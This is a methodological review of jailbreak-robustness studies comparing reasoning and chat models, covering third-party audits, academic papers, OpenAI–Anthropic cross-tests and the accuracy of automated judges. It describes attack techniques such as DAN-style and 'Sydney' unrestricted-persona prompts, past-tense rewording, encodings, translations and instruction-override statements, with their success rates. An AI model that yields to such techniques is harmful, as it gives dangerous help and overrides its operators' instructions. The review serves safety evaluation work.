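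The ranges below are 95% Wilson intervals. The last column comes from subtracting the jailbreak results from the published totals for all 237 prompts.

| Model | Jailbreaks resisted | ASR | Unsafe answers to the 200 other prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 37 of 37 | 0% (0–9%) | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking on) | 37 of 37 | 0% (0–9%) | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 (chat model) | 36 of 37 | 3% (0.5–14%) | 0 |
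| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning model) | 12 of 37 | 68% (51–80%) | 2 |
| Grok-3 ("Think" mode) | 1 of 37 | 97% (86–99.5%) | not run |

Jailbreaks produced 25 of R1's 27 unsafe answers. On the other 200 prompts, R1 gave 2 unsafe answers and o1 gave 5, a difference too small to mean much. The press article *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet* (Lazzaro, 2025) reported unsafe rates of 2% for o1 and 11% for R1 as if they applied to those 200 prompts, but they are the rates for all 237. The rates for the 200 alone are 2.5% for o1 and 1% for R1.

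"Unsafe" also covered more than it does in most jailbreak research. Lazzaro's examples include slightly biased hiring recommendations and risky investment advice without a disclaimer, so o1's five unsafe answers may have been fairly mild.

The harmless questions were meant to identify models that refuse too much. In tests by Chao and colleagues, PAIR never jailbroke Llama 2, but the model also refused more than 60% of their harmless questions. Holistic AI's *ChatGPT 4.5 Jailbreaking & Red Teaming Analysis* describes GPT-4.5's answers to the harmless questions as appropriate and informative. The audits of o1 and Claude report only counts of safe and unsafe answers, not refusal rates, so it isn't clear how much of the models' perfect scores came from excessive caution.

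### What zero successes in 37 allows

o1's score of 37 out of 37 is compatible with a true jailbreak success rate of several percent. Suppose each prompt of this kind has the same chance *p* of working on o1, independently of the others. The chance that all 37 fail is then (1 − *p*)^37, which is 47% if *p* is 2% and 15% if *p* is 5%. It falls just below 5%, the usual threshold for a surprising result, when *p* is about 8%.

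After zero successes in *n* tries, the upper 95% limit is about 3/*n* (the rule of three), which here is 3/37, or 8.1%. The exact one-sided limit is 7.8%, and a two-sided 95% interval reaches 9.4% or 9.5%, depending on the formula. The true jailbreak rate for o1 or Claude could therefore be as high as 8 to 10%. At 8%, an attacker who tried ten such prompts would succeed at least once more than half the time.

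Even this limit is probably optimistic, because the prompts aren't independent. DAN and two others that Holistic AI names, STAN and DUDE, are variations on one trick, in which the model plays a character who ignores the rules. A model that recognises the trick will tend to resist all three, so the 37 prompts provide less information than 37 unrelated attacks would. The limit also doesn't apply to other kinds of attack.

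A larger sample would have helped, since it takes about 300 prompts without a success to lower the upper limit on the jailbreak success rate to 1%. The company had enough prompts for this, as its private library contains over 300,000 adversarial prompts according to SiliconANGLE's *Holistic AI report* (2025).

### A chat model did as well

The difference between o1's 37 and GPT-4.5's 36 is too small to show that o1 is more robust. If the two models were equally robust and exactly one prompt succeeded against one of them, that model would be GPT-4.5 half the time. If o1 failed on none, GPT-4.5 would have had to fail on six prompts for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

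GPT-4.5's one failure came on a prompt that told it to become an unrestricted chatbot called Sydney. It took the name, greeted the user and asked what was on their mind. Holistic AI marked this as unsafe because the model should not have adopted the persona. But the answer contained nothing harmful, so a judge that looked for harmful content would have given GPT-4.5 a perfect score too. Marking adopted personas as unsafe may also have inflated the failure counts for R1 and Grok-3. It can't explain all of those failures, since Holistic AI found that R1, once jailbroken, answered further harmful questions without restriction.

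The only chat model in the audits matched the two best reasoning models, and the other two reasoning models did very badly. Axios' *Threat spotlight* rightly compared GPT-4.5 with o1, reporting that GPT-4.5 performed similarly without being designed for reasoning. The audits are decent evidence that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet resist old, familiar jailbreaks, but they give no evidence that reasoning is the cause.

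o1 scored far higher than GPT-4.5 on OpenAI's own StrongREJECT test, but the 37 prompts in the audits were probably too easy to reveal such a difference. The audits therefore don't show that reasoning is useless against jailbreaks.

The audit library doesn't include the earlier chat models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so neither has a published score on these 37 prompts. Months later, Holistic AI (2025) launched a site that ranks more than 20 models, partly on jailbreak resistance, but the site uses its own private tests, so its rankings can't replace those scores. The company's audits also don't include Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off, though other testers have compared the model with thinking on and off. The library has no chat model from DeepSeek or xAI, so the poor scores of R1 and Grok-3 don't show that reasoning made those models worse.

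A perfect score in 2025 may not have required any improvement over the GPT-4 of 2023. In the 2023 PAIR paper, popular jailbreak templates succeeded against GPT-4 3% of the time. At that rate, a model would have about one chance in three of resisting all 37 prompts, and about a 70% chance of resisting at least 36. This is a rough guide, because the templates and requests were different.

### A larger scan of four reasoning models

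Protect AI, an American security company, used a much longer list of prompts and got less favorable results. For *Assessing the Security of 4 Popular AI Reasoning Models*, it ran the attack library from its testing product, Recon, on o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen3-30B-A3B (an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba) and R1. It rated o4-mini and Claude low risk, Qwen3 medium risk and R1 high risk.

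The "low risk" label is generous, since close to 120 attacks succeeded against o4-mini and more than 100 against Claude. Overall, 65% of attacks on R1 succeeded. Protect AI puts that at 2.6 times the rate for o4-mini, so about a quarter of the attacks on o4-mini worked.

These numbers are consistent with the perfect scores because the scan covered much more than jailbreaks. Recon's six categories include prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions) and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. Nearly a quarter of the successful attacks on o4-mini involved political opinions, which few people would call a jailbreak. Protect AI found o4-mini strong in the jailbreak category, where R1 failed 73% of the time, close to the 68% in the smaller audit.

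The reasoning-model scan had no chat model in it, but the company ran the same library on several chat models in separate tests. Protect AI's *GPT-4.1 Assessment* covers an OpenAI chat model released in the same month as o4-mini, along with two smaller versions. Its *Llama 4 Series Vulnerability Assessment* covers two chat models from Meta. Both assessments describe a library of more than 450 prompts, and the Llama 4 results imply about 460 per scan. The figures marked "about" in this table are estimates that rest on that number or on the published ratio for o4-mini:

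| Model | Kind | Overall ASR | Risk rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | reasoning | about 25% | low |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | thinking setting not stated | about 22% or more | low |
| GPT-4.1 | chat | about 33–42% | medium |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | chat | about 42% | medium |
| Llama 4 Maverick | chat | 49% | medium |
| Llama 4 Scout | chat | 56.7% | medium |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | reasoning | more than twice Claude's | medium |
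| DeepSeek R1 | reasoning | 65% | high |

The comparison of o4-mini with GPT-4.1 is the closest either company came to testing OpenAI's claim, and it favors the reasoning model. Between about 155 and 190 attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, roughly 1.3 to 1.6 times as many as against o4-mini. That is a real but modest gain if the two scans used the same prompts. The prompts may have differed, because the company adds new attacks every week, according to its product page, *Deploy LLM applications securely, and with confidence*. The totals also include attacks other than jailbreaks, so the gain on jailbreaks alone could be larger or smaller.

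Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result is harder to use because Protect AI doesn't state whether thinking mode was on. Protect AI calls it a reasoning model, but if thinking mode was off, the audit tested it as a chat model.

R1 did worse than every chat model in the table. The company concludes that adding reasoning may not make a model secure and that a lot depends on training. It suggests that R1 learned to collect rewards in safety training without learning to avoid harm, but offers no experiment to support this.

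### What the two companies made public

Outsiders can check only part of this work. The 200 plain prompts are public, but the 37 jailbreaks came partly from private datasets. Holistic AI names only a few of the jailbreaks and prints one, the Sydney prompt, in full. It doesn't identify the language model that did the first round of grading or publish the safety criteria. It also withheld R1's unsafe answers, citing responsible disclosure.

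Protect AI names the six categories in its prompt library and prints a few shortened examples, but the library itself is part of its product. It says its risk score combines the success rate with the severity of the prompts and the complexity of the techniques, but doesn't say how it weighs them.

Nobody else can run GPT-4o on the same 37 prompts to supply the missing baseline, because the prompts are withheld. Chao and colleagues list withheld prompts among the main obstacles to reproducing jailbreak research, though there are decent reasons to keep working jailbreaks private.

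Both companies also had a commercial interest in their findings. The Claude audit ends with an invitation to schedule a demo, and Protect AI, which sells safeguards for AI models, concludes that no model is ready for customers without additional safeguards. Palo Alto Networks (2025), a large cybersecurity company, completed its purchase of Protect AI that July. Neither auditor had an obvious reason to favor reasoning models over chat models, so their commercial interest is more a reason to doubt the headlines than to doubt the counts.

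### Why a fixed list misses so much

Chao and colleagues' 2024 tests of GPT-4 showed that a fixed prompt can miss weaknesses that other attacks expose. The most popular template from a public jailbreak site failed on all 100 of their harmful requests, and they think OpenAI had probably patched it. PAIR succeeded on 34% of the same requests, and an attack that combined a hand-written template with a random search for a suffix succeeded on 78%.

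Sending the same prompt again can also produce a different result. Protect AI showed R1 refusing to explain how to get away with murder, then complying after several tries. A test that sends each prompt once would rate that model safe or unsafe by chance.

Fixed lists also go out of date, and once they are replaced, new results can't be compared with older ones. Holistic AI's *Proactive AI Governance Could've Helped the Grok 4 Launch* reported that 90% of jailbreaks worked on Grok 4 in July 2025, but the company had by then switched to a new set of 100 prompts. The drop from Grok-3's 97% therefore doesn't show that Grok 4 resists jailbreaks better.

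Fixed prompts have become a weaker test of jailbreak resistance as models have improved. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on two newer Claude models, using 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises for these requests had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapt.

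## o3-mini in academic safety comparisons, 2025 and 2026

University researchers tested o3-mini several times in 2025, often alongside DeepSeek R1, and found o3-mini much safer than R1. These results have little bearing on OpenAI's claim, which compared o3-mini with GPT-4o. R1 is also a reasoning model, and few of the tests included GPT-4o or any other OpenAI chat model.

### o3-mini beside R1 and two chat models

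The broadest comparison is *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at two University of California campuses and Cisco. It covers three reasoning models (o3-mini, R1 and R1-70b) and two chat models (Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3). R1-70b is a version of Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek trained to reason like R1. The paper uses GPT-4o only as the judge.

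Four of the tests use harmful requests without a jailbreak. AirBench has 5,694 requests based on government regulations and company policies. The others ask for help with cyberattacks (377 requests), try to misuse a tool that runs code (500), or tell the model to deceive a simulated victim in a phishing conversation (200). The team also ran 810 jailbreaks from a public set called WildGuard and 251 prompt injections. The paper reports some results as safety rates, which this table converts so that lower is safer throughout:

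| Test | o3-mini | R1 | R1-70b | Llama 3.3 (chat) | DeepSeek V3 (chat) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AirBench | 29.9% | 48.4% | 54.0% | 47.1% | 61.2% |
| Cyberattack help | 19.1% | 92.6% | 77.7% | 72.9% | 85.4% |
| Code tool misuse | 4.6% | 50.4% | 56.8% | 29.6% | 17.8% |
| Phishing | 5.0% | 100% | 100% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Jailbreaks | 56.6% | 73.9% | 74.6% | 82.1% | 84.6% |
| Prompt injection | 15.5% | 40.2% | 39.0% | 25.1% | 34.3% |

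o3-mini had the lowest rate on every test. On the jailbreaks it was 26 percentage points safer than Llama 3.3 and 28 points safer than V3, with a margin of error of about 4 points on each gap. But both chat models come from other developers, so beating them doesn't show that o3-mini would beat GPT-4o.

o3-mini's lead over the two chat models is also smaller on jailbreaks than on plain requests. The chat models helped with cyberattacks about four times as often as o3-mini did, but gave in to jailbreaks only about one and a half times as often. More than half of the jailbreaks worked on o3-mini.

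Extra caution explains little of this. Counting partial refusals, o3-mini refused 7.2% of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the other models refused 2% to 5%.

The jailbreak figures may not be pure attack success rates, because WildGuard contains harmless prompts as well as harmful ones and the 810 prompts used may include some. The paper also gives two results for R1. Its main jailbreak table lists 73.9%, but a later table lists 33.2% of R1's final answers on WildGuard as safe, which implies 66.8%. Using the lower figure reduces o3-mini's lead over R1 from 17 points to 10.

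### The pre-deployment test with ASTRAL

OpenAI gave researchers from Mondragon University and the University of Seville, in Spain, early access to a beta version of o3-mini. They compared it with GPT-4o and reported the results in *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers used ASTRAL, their own tool, in which a language model writes unsafe prompts. Each prompt combines one of 14 topics with one of six styles, such as slang or role-play, and one of five persuasion techniques, such as citing an expert. The full version also searches recent news so that the prompts are unlikely to be in the tested model's training data. The prompts are only mildly disguised and are closer to what an ordinary user might type than to the prompts PAIR writes. Unlike PAIR, ASTRAL doesn't revise a prompt after a refusal.

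GPT-3.5 judged the answers, and the researchers checked every answer it marked as unsafe or uncertain. They confirmed 87 unsafe answers to the 10,080 prompts, or 0.9%. Of those, 33 were about politics and other controversial topics, where people disagree about what is unsafe. The researchers mention a borderline case in which o3-mini gave arguments for civilian use of firearms, and they note that readers in Spain and elsewhere might judge it differently.

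GPT-3.5 judged the answers, and nobody rechecked the ones it labelled safe. *ASTRAL* (2025), the team's paper introducing the tool, reported that GPT-3.5 missed about one unsafe answer in ten when tested as a judge.

The team had already run 3,780 of the prompts on older OpenAI models for that paper, which makes a comparison possible:

| Model | Answers the judge marked unsafe | Unsafe answers confirmed by people |
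| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 752 | not checked |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 166 | not checked |
| GPT-4o | 215 | not checked |
| o3-mini (beta) | 49 | 32 |

Before any checking by hand, 215 of GPT-4o's answers were counted as unsafe, 4.4 times o3-mini's 49. Hand-checking reduced o3-mini's count to 32, but nobody checked GPT-4o's answers this way, so comparing 215 with 32 would exaggerate the gain.

### How much the filter could explain

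OpenAI's API rejected 4,491 of the 10,080 prompts (45%) with a policy-violation message, apparently before they reached o3-mini. Arrieta and colleagues counted these rejections as safe and state that they tested the whole system, not the model alone. The older models had no such filter when the team tested them.

On the 3,780 shared prompts, the filter was even more active and blocked 2,034 (54%). o3-mini answered the remaining 1,746, and the judge marked 49 of those answers (2.8%) as unsafe. GPT-4o's unsafe rate over all 3,780 prompts was 5.7%. If the blocked prompts were about as dangerous as the rest, o3-mini itself gave unsafe answers about half as often as GPT-4o, and the filter accounts for the rest of the 4.4-fold gap.

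The blocked prompts may well have been more dangerous than the rest, since a filter is meant to catch the worst ones. It is quite possible that o3-mini would have answered 8.2% of them unsafely, about three times its rate on the prompts that got through, and that would have been enough to match GPT-4o's total. But the filter may instead have caught mostly blatant requests that o3-mini would have refused anyway, in which case o3-mini's lower total is due mostly to the model itself.

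Counting GPT-4o's unsafe answers on only the 1,746 prompts that o3-mini answered would largely settle this question. The team released its test data, but its reports give only totals.

o3-mini's lead over R1-70b probably doesn't depend on the filter, though its lead over GPT-4o might. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues ran 1,260 of the same prompts on R1-70b, which is a retrained Llama model and not the full R1. They confirmed 151 unsafe answers from it (12.0%) and 15 from o3-mini (1.2%). The filter blocked 565 of o3-mini's prompts. To match R1-70b, o3-mini would have had to answer 24% of those unsafely, compared with 2% of the prompts that weren't blocked.

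GPT-4o also beat R1-70b on these prompts. The judge marked 79 of GPT-4o's answers as unsafe and 161 of R1-70b's. A model can therefore be much safer than R1-70b without trained reasoning, so o3-mini's wins over DeepSeek's models are weak support for OpenAI's claim.

### Older attacks as baselines in papers about new ones

Papers that introduce a new jailbreak usually include results for a few older ones for comparison. If those results cover both o3-mini and GPT-4o, they can also serve as a test of OpenAI's claim.

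Two papers report baseline results for o3-mini but do not compare reasoning models with chat models. One of them, *HauntAttack* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025), tried five older attacks on 520 requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions. The success rates on o3-mini were 0.2%, 1.0%, 2.4%, 4.5% and 21.9%. The most successful attack puts the request in the past tense. Four of the five attacks worked better on o1-pro, a version of o1 that uses more computing power, and the past-tense attack reached 49.4% there. OpenAI's own ranking was the reverse, with o1 more robust than o3-mini. *HauntAttack* describes all the models it tested as reasoning models, so it has no chat baseline.

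The other paper, *SAGE-CoT*, is an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026. It tested six earlier attacks on o3-mini and o1-mini. Against o3-mini, the attacks' success rates on 50 AdvBench requests ranged from 0% to 86%. H-CoT, an attack designed for reasoning models, had the highest rate, but CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, still succeeded on 56%. GPT-4o again served only as the judge.

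These baseline rows call for caution because researchers who introduce a new attack, like the Pennsylvania and Cisco team, have little reason to tune the older ones. They tend to use default settings that someone else chose for other models. Reviewers may ask for more baselines but can rarely tell whether each one was well tuned.

Comparing success rates from different papers can produce large errors. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports a 2% success rate on GPT-4o for PAIR, which it uses as a baseline. In the University of Pennsylvania and Cisco test, PAIR succeeded on 62% of requests to the same model. Someone who compared the 2% with that test's 16% for o1-preview would conclude that the reasoning model was eight times easier to jailbreak. Different requests and judges can also change success rates. Mehrotra and colleagues, who created TAP, noted that their success rates for PAIR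 differed from those its creators had published.

Some baseline rows also contain clear errors or odd jumps between benchmarks. *SAGE-CoT* reports a 61.76% success rate for CodeAttack on o3-mini over 54 StrongREJECT requests, but no whole number of successes out of 54 gives that percentage. A persuasion-based attack succeeded on 84% of AdvBench requests to a DeepSeek model but only 6% of StrongREJECT requests to the same model.

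It is therefore safest to compare models only within one paper, where the same team ran the same attack. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?*, make that possible for o1-preview and GPT-4o. They counted an attack as successful only if a GPT-4 judge gave the answer the maximum harm score of 5:

| Older attack | Requests | o1-preview | GPT-4o |
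| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 520 | 27.0% | 59.1% |
| FlipAttack (reversed text) | 520 | 5.7% | 11.5% |
| FFA (asks for a "false" procedure) | 520 | 9.1% | 3.7% |
| ActorAttack (several turns) | 50 | 0% | 50.0% |

o1-preview did at least twice as well on three of the four attacks. FFA went the other way, and with 520 requests the difference is too large to be chance. The zero for ActorAttack is doubtful. Its creators had reported success against o1-preview, and Lu and colleagues say they could not reproduce it, perhaps because they had a different version of the model.

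Using the same weak attack settings on both models doesn't necessarily make the comparison fair. DeepInception dates from 2023, before reasoning models, so its defaults may be better suited to attacking GPT-4o than o1-preview. A tester who adapted the prompts to each model might find a smaller gap, as the Pennsylvania and Cisco team did with its stronger attack. Still, these results broadly agree with that team's finding that o1-preview is harder to jailbreak than GPT-4o. They don't cover o3-mini, which Lu and colleagues used only for an illustrative example.

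### How often a jailbreak works and how much harm it does

Lu and colleagues were mainly interested in how harmful a model's answers are when a jailbreak succeeds. An attack success rate counts a vague harmful answer the same, or nearly the same, as a precise set of instructions. If a reasoning model complies less often but gives more detail when it does, harm could increase even as the success rate falls.

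They put this into a simple model. An answer *T* covers *K* topics, and each topic *P* has a degree of danger *f(P)* and a level of detail *h(P)*. The harm in the answer is the sum of the products:

H(T) = f(P₁)h(P₁) + … + f(P_K)h(P_K)

The expected harm from a jailbreak is the probability that the prompt produces dangerous output, times the average harm of that output. Reasoning lowers the probability because the model has more chances to notice a problem, but it raises the average harm because the model works out more detail.

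Lu and colleagues assume that reasoning removes dangerous content faster than safe content, and they argue informally that detail tends to increase. Which effect is larger can't be determined from the mathematics, so it has to be measured.

These comparisons used the paper's own new attack because nearly every model answered it, which made it possible to compare the content of the answers. A judge saw two answers to the same request and picked the more harmful and specific one. A score above 1 means that the judge picked the reasoning model's answer more often than the chat model's. For o1-preview against GPT-4o, the scores were 1.33, 1.46 and 1.12 with three language models as judges, and 1.73 with human volunteers, who picked o1-preview's answer about 63% of the time, counting draws as half. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ scored closer to even against a chat model of the same size, at 0.77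 to 1.11.

This is some evidence that o1-preview's harmful answers are more detailed, but other figures in the study suggest that o1-preview is less harmful. Under the same attack, 87.7% of GPT-4o's answers got the maximum harm score, compared with 71.2% of o1-preview's. The study also reports an automated safety score of 9.38 for this pair and treats it as evidence that o1-preview is more harmful, but by the study's own definition, a score above 1 means that the first model, o1-preview, is safer.

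Results for the older attacks are also inconsistent. With FFA, o1-preview answered fewer requests than GPT-4o (18% against 26%), but about half of its answers got the maximum score, compared with one in seven of GPT-4o's. With DeepInception, o1-preview's answers got the maximum score less often than GPT-4o's (46% against 85%).

Zhou and colleagues found clearer signs of the effect in DeepSeek's models. They took AirBench requests that both models in a pair had answered unsafely and used two automated raters to score how helpful each answer was. R1 scored higher than V3, and R1-70b scored higher than Llama 3.3. R1 also averaged 2.89 out of 5 for phishing skill, compared with 2.17 for V3. The raters were trained to reward helpfulness in general, so their scores may partly reflect tidy formatting and length.

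Neither study shows how o3-mini's worst answers compare with GPT-4o's. Zhou and colleagues considered o3-mini's skill score not comparable because it attempted so few phishing attacks. Only Arrieta and colleagues directly observed how severe its unsafe answers were. They found many of them borderline and R1-70b's more detailed and severe, but R1-70b is also a reasoning model.

Even if reasoning models give more harmful answers when jailbroken, the extra harm has to be large to outweigh the lower success rate. DeepInception succeeded 2.2 times as often on GPT-4o as on o1-preview, so o1-preview's successful answers would have to be 2.2 times as harmful on average for the total harm to be equal. Pairwise preferences can't establish this because they record only which answer is worse, not how much worse it is.

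### The strength of the evidence on o3-mini

The independent evidence that o3-mini resists jailbreaks better than GPT-4o is weak. The ASTRAL comparison is the only direct one among these studies, but its harmful requests were only mildly disguised, and o3-mini had a filter that GPT-4o didn't. The comparison makes OpenAI's claim somewhat more likely but doesn't show how large the gain is. OpenAI's own results don't settle the size either, because o3-mini scored twice as high as GPT-4o on StrongREJECT but performed almost the same against human attackers.

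The evidence for o1-preview is stronger, because two separate teams ran known jailbreaks on both it and GPT-4o. It would be a mistake to apply that result to o3-mini, a smaller model that did worse than o1 in most of OpenAI's tests. Running the six older attack methods from *SAGE-CoT* on GPT-4o, with the same requests and judge, would take about 600 more attempts and would test OpenAI's claim better than another comparison with R1.

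## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models, 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside its own reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and its chat models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Few studies of o3-mini had included an OpenAI chat model, so these tests provided a mostly missing comparison between OpenAI's reasoning and chat models, although OpenAI ran them itself.

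OpenAI ran most of its tests with Claude's thinking on and labelled the results where it was off. Both companies relaxed some of their models' external safeguards, so a filter is less likely to explain these results than those of the Spanish team's test of o3-mini, where OpenAI's API rejected 45% of the prompts.

### An outside test for Claude only

OpenAI did not build Claude, so its results for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 count as outside testing. Its results for o3, o4-mini and the two GPT models don't, because OpenAI was grading its own models with requests, attacks and a judge it had chosen. It had also reported earlier models' scores on versions of the same jailbreak test, so its developers had a chance to fix the weaknesses the test reveals.

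Only the comparison of o3 with GPT-4o bears on OpenAI's claim, but it is an in-house result. The comparison of Claude with GPT-4o is closer to an outside test, but it is weak evidence about reasoning because the two models come from different developers.

OpenAI wrote that it was not aiming for exact comparisons, because each company knows its own models much better than the other's, and it warned against sweeping claims based on the results. The two companies later came close to another such agreement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.

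### StrongREJECT v2

The main jailbreak test was StrongREJECT v2, OpenAI's adaptation of the public StrongREJECT benchmark. It has 60 requests, which OpenAI selected to cover things its policies prohibit. Each request comes in about 20 variants. Some are translated into another language, some include distracting instructions, and some include a statement that the model may ignore its earlier instructions.

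Each model gave about 1,200 answers. The score, goodness@0.1, depends only on the two worst answers to each request, and a higher score means a safer model.

OpenAI found that all four reasoning models strongly resisted jailbreaks, though each failed on at least a few prompts. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly easier to jailbreak. The written findings don't include scores, but OpenAI had earlier reported 0.37 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for o1 on the same metric, which gives a rough idea of how large the gap between chat and reasoning models can be.

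The models also failed in different ways:

| Models | Attacks that still worked |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Mainly rewording in the past tense, with scattered successes for light disguises and simple encodings |
| o3 | Mainly encoded requests, a few translations into less common languages, and some combinations of attacks |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Rewording in the past tense, much more consistently than for the reasoning models, as well as light disguises and encodings |

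Older attacks, such as role-play as an unrestricted AI and long runs of fake examples, mostly failed against Claude. Both Claude models answered a few of the harmful requests without a jailbreak. OpenAI suggests that these answers reflect small gaps in policy, which would have little to do with resistance to attack.

Claude also resisted some requests in languages such as Guaraní apparently because it didn't understand them. This counts as robustness in a jailbreak test, but a later model that knows the language better could lose that resistance.

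The past-tense results are also debatable. In one case that OpenAI lists as a failure, both Claude models described how people had promoted racism historically, citing examples such as segregation laws and pseudoscience, and said that knowing this helps to counter it. Much of this information is in history textbooks. OpenAI's example for o4-mini is easier to call harmful, because the model explained in detail how to fake a restaurant's hygiene records. OpenAI's researchers had the same difficulty with reworded requests in their earlier compute study.

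### The judge's mistakes

OpenAI's automated judge scored Claude slightly below o3 and o4-mini. Staff then read many of the apparent failures and concluded that the judge's errors caused most of the gap.

In the typical error, the judge penalized a model for steering the user towards something acceptable instead of refusing outright. One request was for help hiding a landlord's discrimination against tenants. Sonnet 4 said it wouldn't advise on discrimination and then listed lawful criteria, and the judge marked this as safe. Opus 4 listed much the same criteria without first refusing, and the judge marked it as a failure. The judge also penalized answers that only appeared to comply with the request, such as a list of free video sites that were all legal.

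OpenAI found such errors for every model, but they were more common for Claude. It argued that the gap between the reasoning models and the GPT chat models was real, because the chat models had many more genuine failures.

The correction in Claude's favour is credible because it removes a lead that OpenAI had an interest in keeping. But OpenAI doesn't say how many answers its staff read or how many verdicts they reversed. The staff also seem to have checked only apparent failures, so any harmful answers the judge missed would still count as safe.

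A few grading errors can greatly lower a model's goodness@0.1 score. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge randomly gives some of the model's answers the worst possible grade. With 20 answers per request, the model would score about 0.90 if the judge made this mistake 1% of the time, 0.80 at 2% and 0.55 at 5%. A plain average would be 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95. At an error rate just under 8%, the model would score 0.37, the same as GPT-4o in OpenAI's earlier tests.

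Real errors cluster on certain requests, which makes the effect smaller. Still, GPT-4o's low score would be weak evidence without the University of Pennsylvania and Cisco test, in which PAIR and TAP jailbroke GPT-4o on most requests and three people had to confirm every success.

### How accurate common judges are

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared human labels with the verdicts of eight judges from other jailbreak papers and benchmarks. They ran 11 jailbreak methods on GPT-4o mini, a small chat model, and discarded answers that contained a refusal phrase, since those are easy to grade. This left 330 answers. An answer counted as a successful jailbreak only if the model had understood the request and answered it completely, and 73 answers (22%) met this standard.

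A judge that marked all these answers as failures would be right 78% of the time. The most accurate of the eight, the StrongREJECT rubric, was right 81% of the time. The team's own judge, JailMeter, which extracts the relevant parts of an answer before grading them, was right 97% of the time.

Accuracy hides the direction of the errors. The last column of this table shows the attack success rate that each judge would have reported on these answers, calculated from the published precision and recall:

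| Judge | Accuracy | ASR it would report (true rate 22%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JailMeter | 97% | 22% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 81% | 8% |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 80% | 35% |
| Llama Guard (a safety classifier) with a refusal filter | 78% | 0% |
| Judge from the paper that introduced the past-tense attack | 69% | 42% |
| JailbreakRadar (a benchmark's judge) | 29% | 92% |

On the same answers, these judges would give success rates ranging from 0% to 92%. The StrongREJECT rubric missed about three quarters of the real jailbreaks, while JailbreakRadar caught nearly all of them but also labeled most of the failed attempts as jailbreaks.

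The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older judges because Huang and colleagues built both the test set and the winning judge, and they count a jailbreak as successful only if the answer is complete. Someone worried about weapons might reasonably count a partial answer too, so part of the older judges' measured error comes from differing definitions of a jailbreak.

A rubric's accuracy also depends on the language model that applies it. When Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, regraded the same 330 answers with a different model instead of GPT-4o mini, the StrongREJECT rubric's accuracy rose from 81% to 93%, higher than JailMeter's. The most accurate judge in the comparison, at 95%, was JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and grades the answer to each.

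In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) found that success rates varied even more across three small judge models. They attacked a small open model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, with PAIR and scored the answers with the StrongREJECT rubric. The success rate was 26% with one judge model, 88% with another and 92% with the third. With a plain yes-or-no question instead of the rubric, an improved version of GCG had a success rate of 6% with one judge and 88% with another. The judge model also guided each attack, so weaker attacks rather than stricter grading may explain part of these differences.

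Davis and colleagues also tested the rubric on refusals, where the correct score is zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores were off by about 0.3 on average, both for blunt refusals and for refusals that offered a safe alternative. OpenAI's judge must have been much more accurate on blunt refusals, because otherwise no model could have done well on StrongREJECT v2.

### How false positives change a measured gain

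HarmBench's trained classifier, in Huang and colleagues' test, caught 85% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 21% of the failures. Suppose a judge with these error rates grades 100 answers from each of two models, and the chat model truly gives in five times as often as the reasoning model:

| | Chat model | Reasoning model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real jailbreaks | 50 | 10 |
| Real jailbreaks the judge catches | 42.5 | 8.5 |
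| Safe answers the judge wrongly flags | 10.5 | 18.9 |
| Reported ASR | 53% | 27% |

The judge's errors reduce the fivefold gain to a twofold one. They add more false jailbreaks to the safer model's count because it gives more safe answers that the judge can misread, and over two thirds of its reported jailbreaks are false. The effect would usually be smaller in a full test because many safe answers are plain refusals, which Huang and colleagues had removed.

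A judge that makes the same errors on both models can hide a real gain in robustness, but it can produce a false gain only if its error rates differ between the models. Suppose two models both give in on 5% of requests, and the judge catches every real jailbreak. If it wrongly flags 1% of one model's safe answers and 10% of the other's, it will report rates of about 6% and 14.5%, even though the models are equally robust. OpenAI thinks something like this happened to Claude, because the judge misclassified its tactful redirections more often than o3's refusals.

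But correcting these errors would probably widen the gap between Claude and the GPT chat models, because the judge made more of them on Claude.

### The tutor test

In OpenAI's other jailbreak test, a system message told the model to act as a math tutor who guides students without giving away the answer. The user then argued for an exception in ordinary language, without encodings or elaborate templates.

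A model that fails this test reveals the solution to a math problem, which is harmless. It disobeys whoever set up the tutor, but it doesn't do anything its safety training teaches it to refuse. The test therefore measures how well a model follows its instructions under persuasion, which is related to jailbreak resistance but not the same.

OpenAI reported that o3 and o4-mini did very well and that the GPT chat models did less well. Surprisingly, Sonnet 4 with thinking off was one of the two best performers and beat Opus 4 with thinking on by a wide margin.

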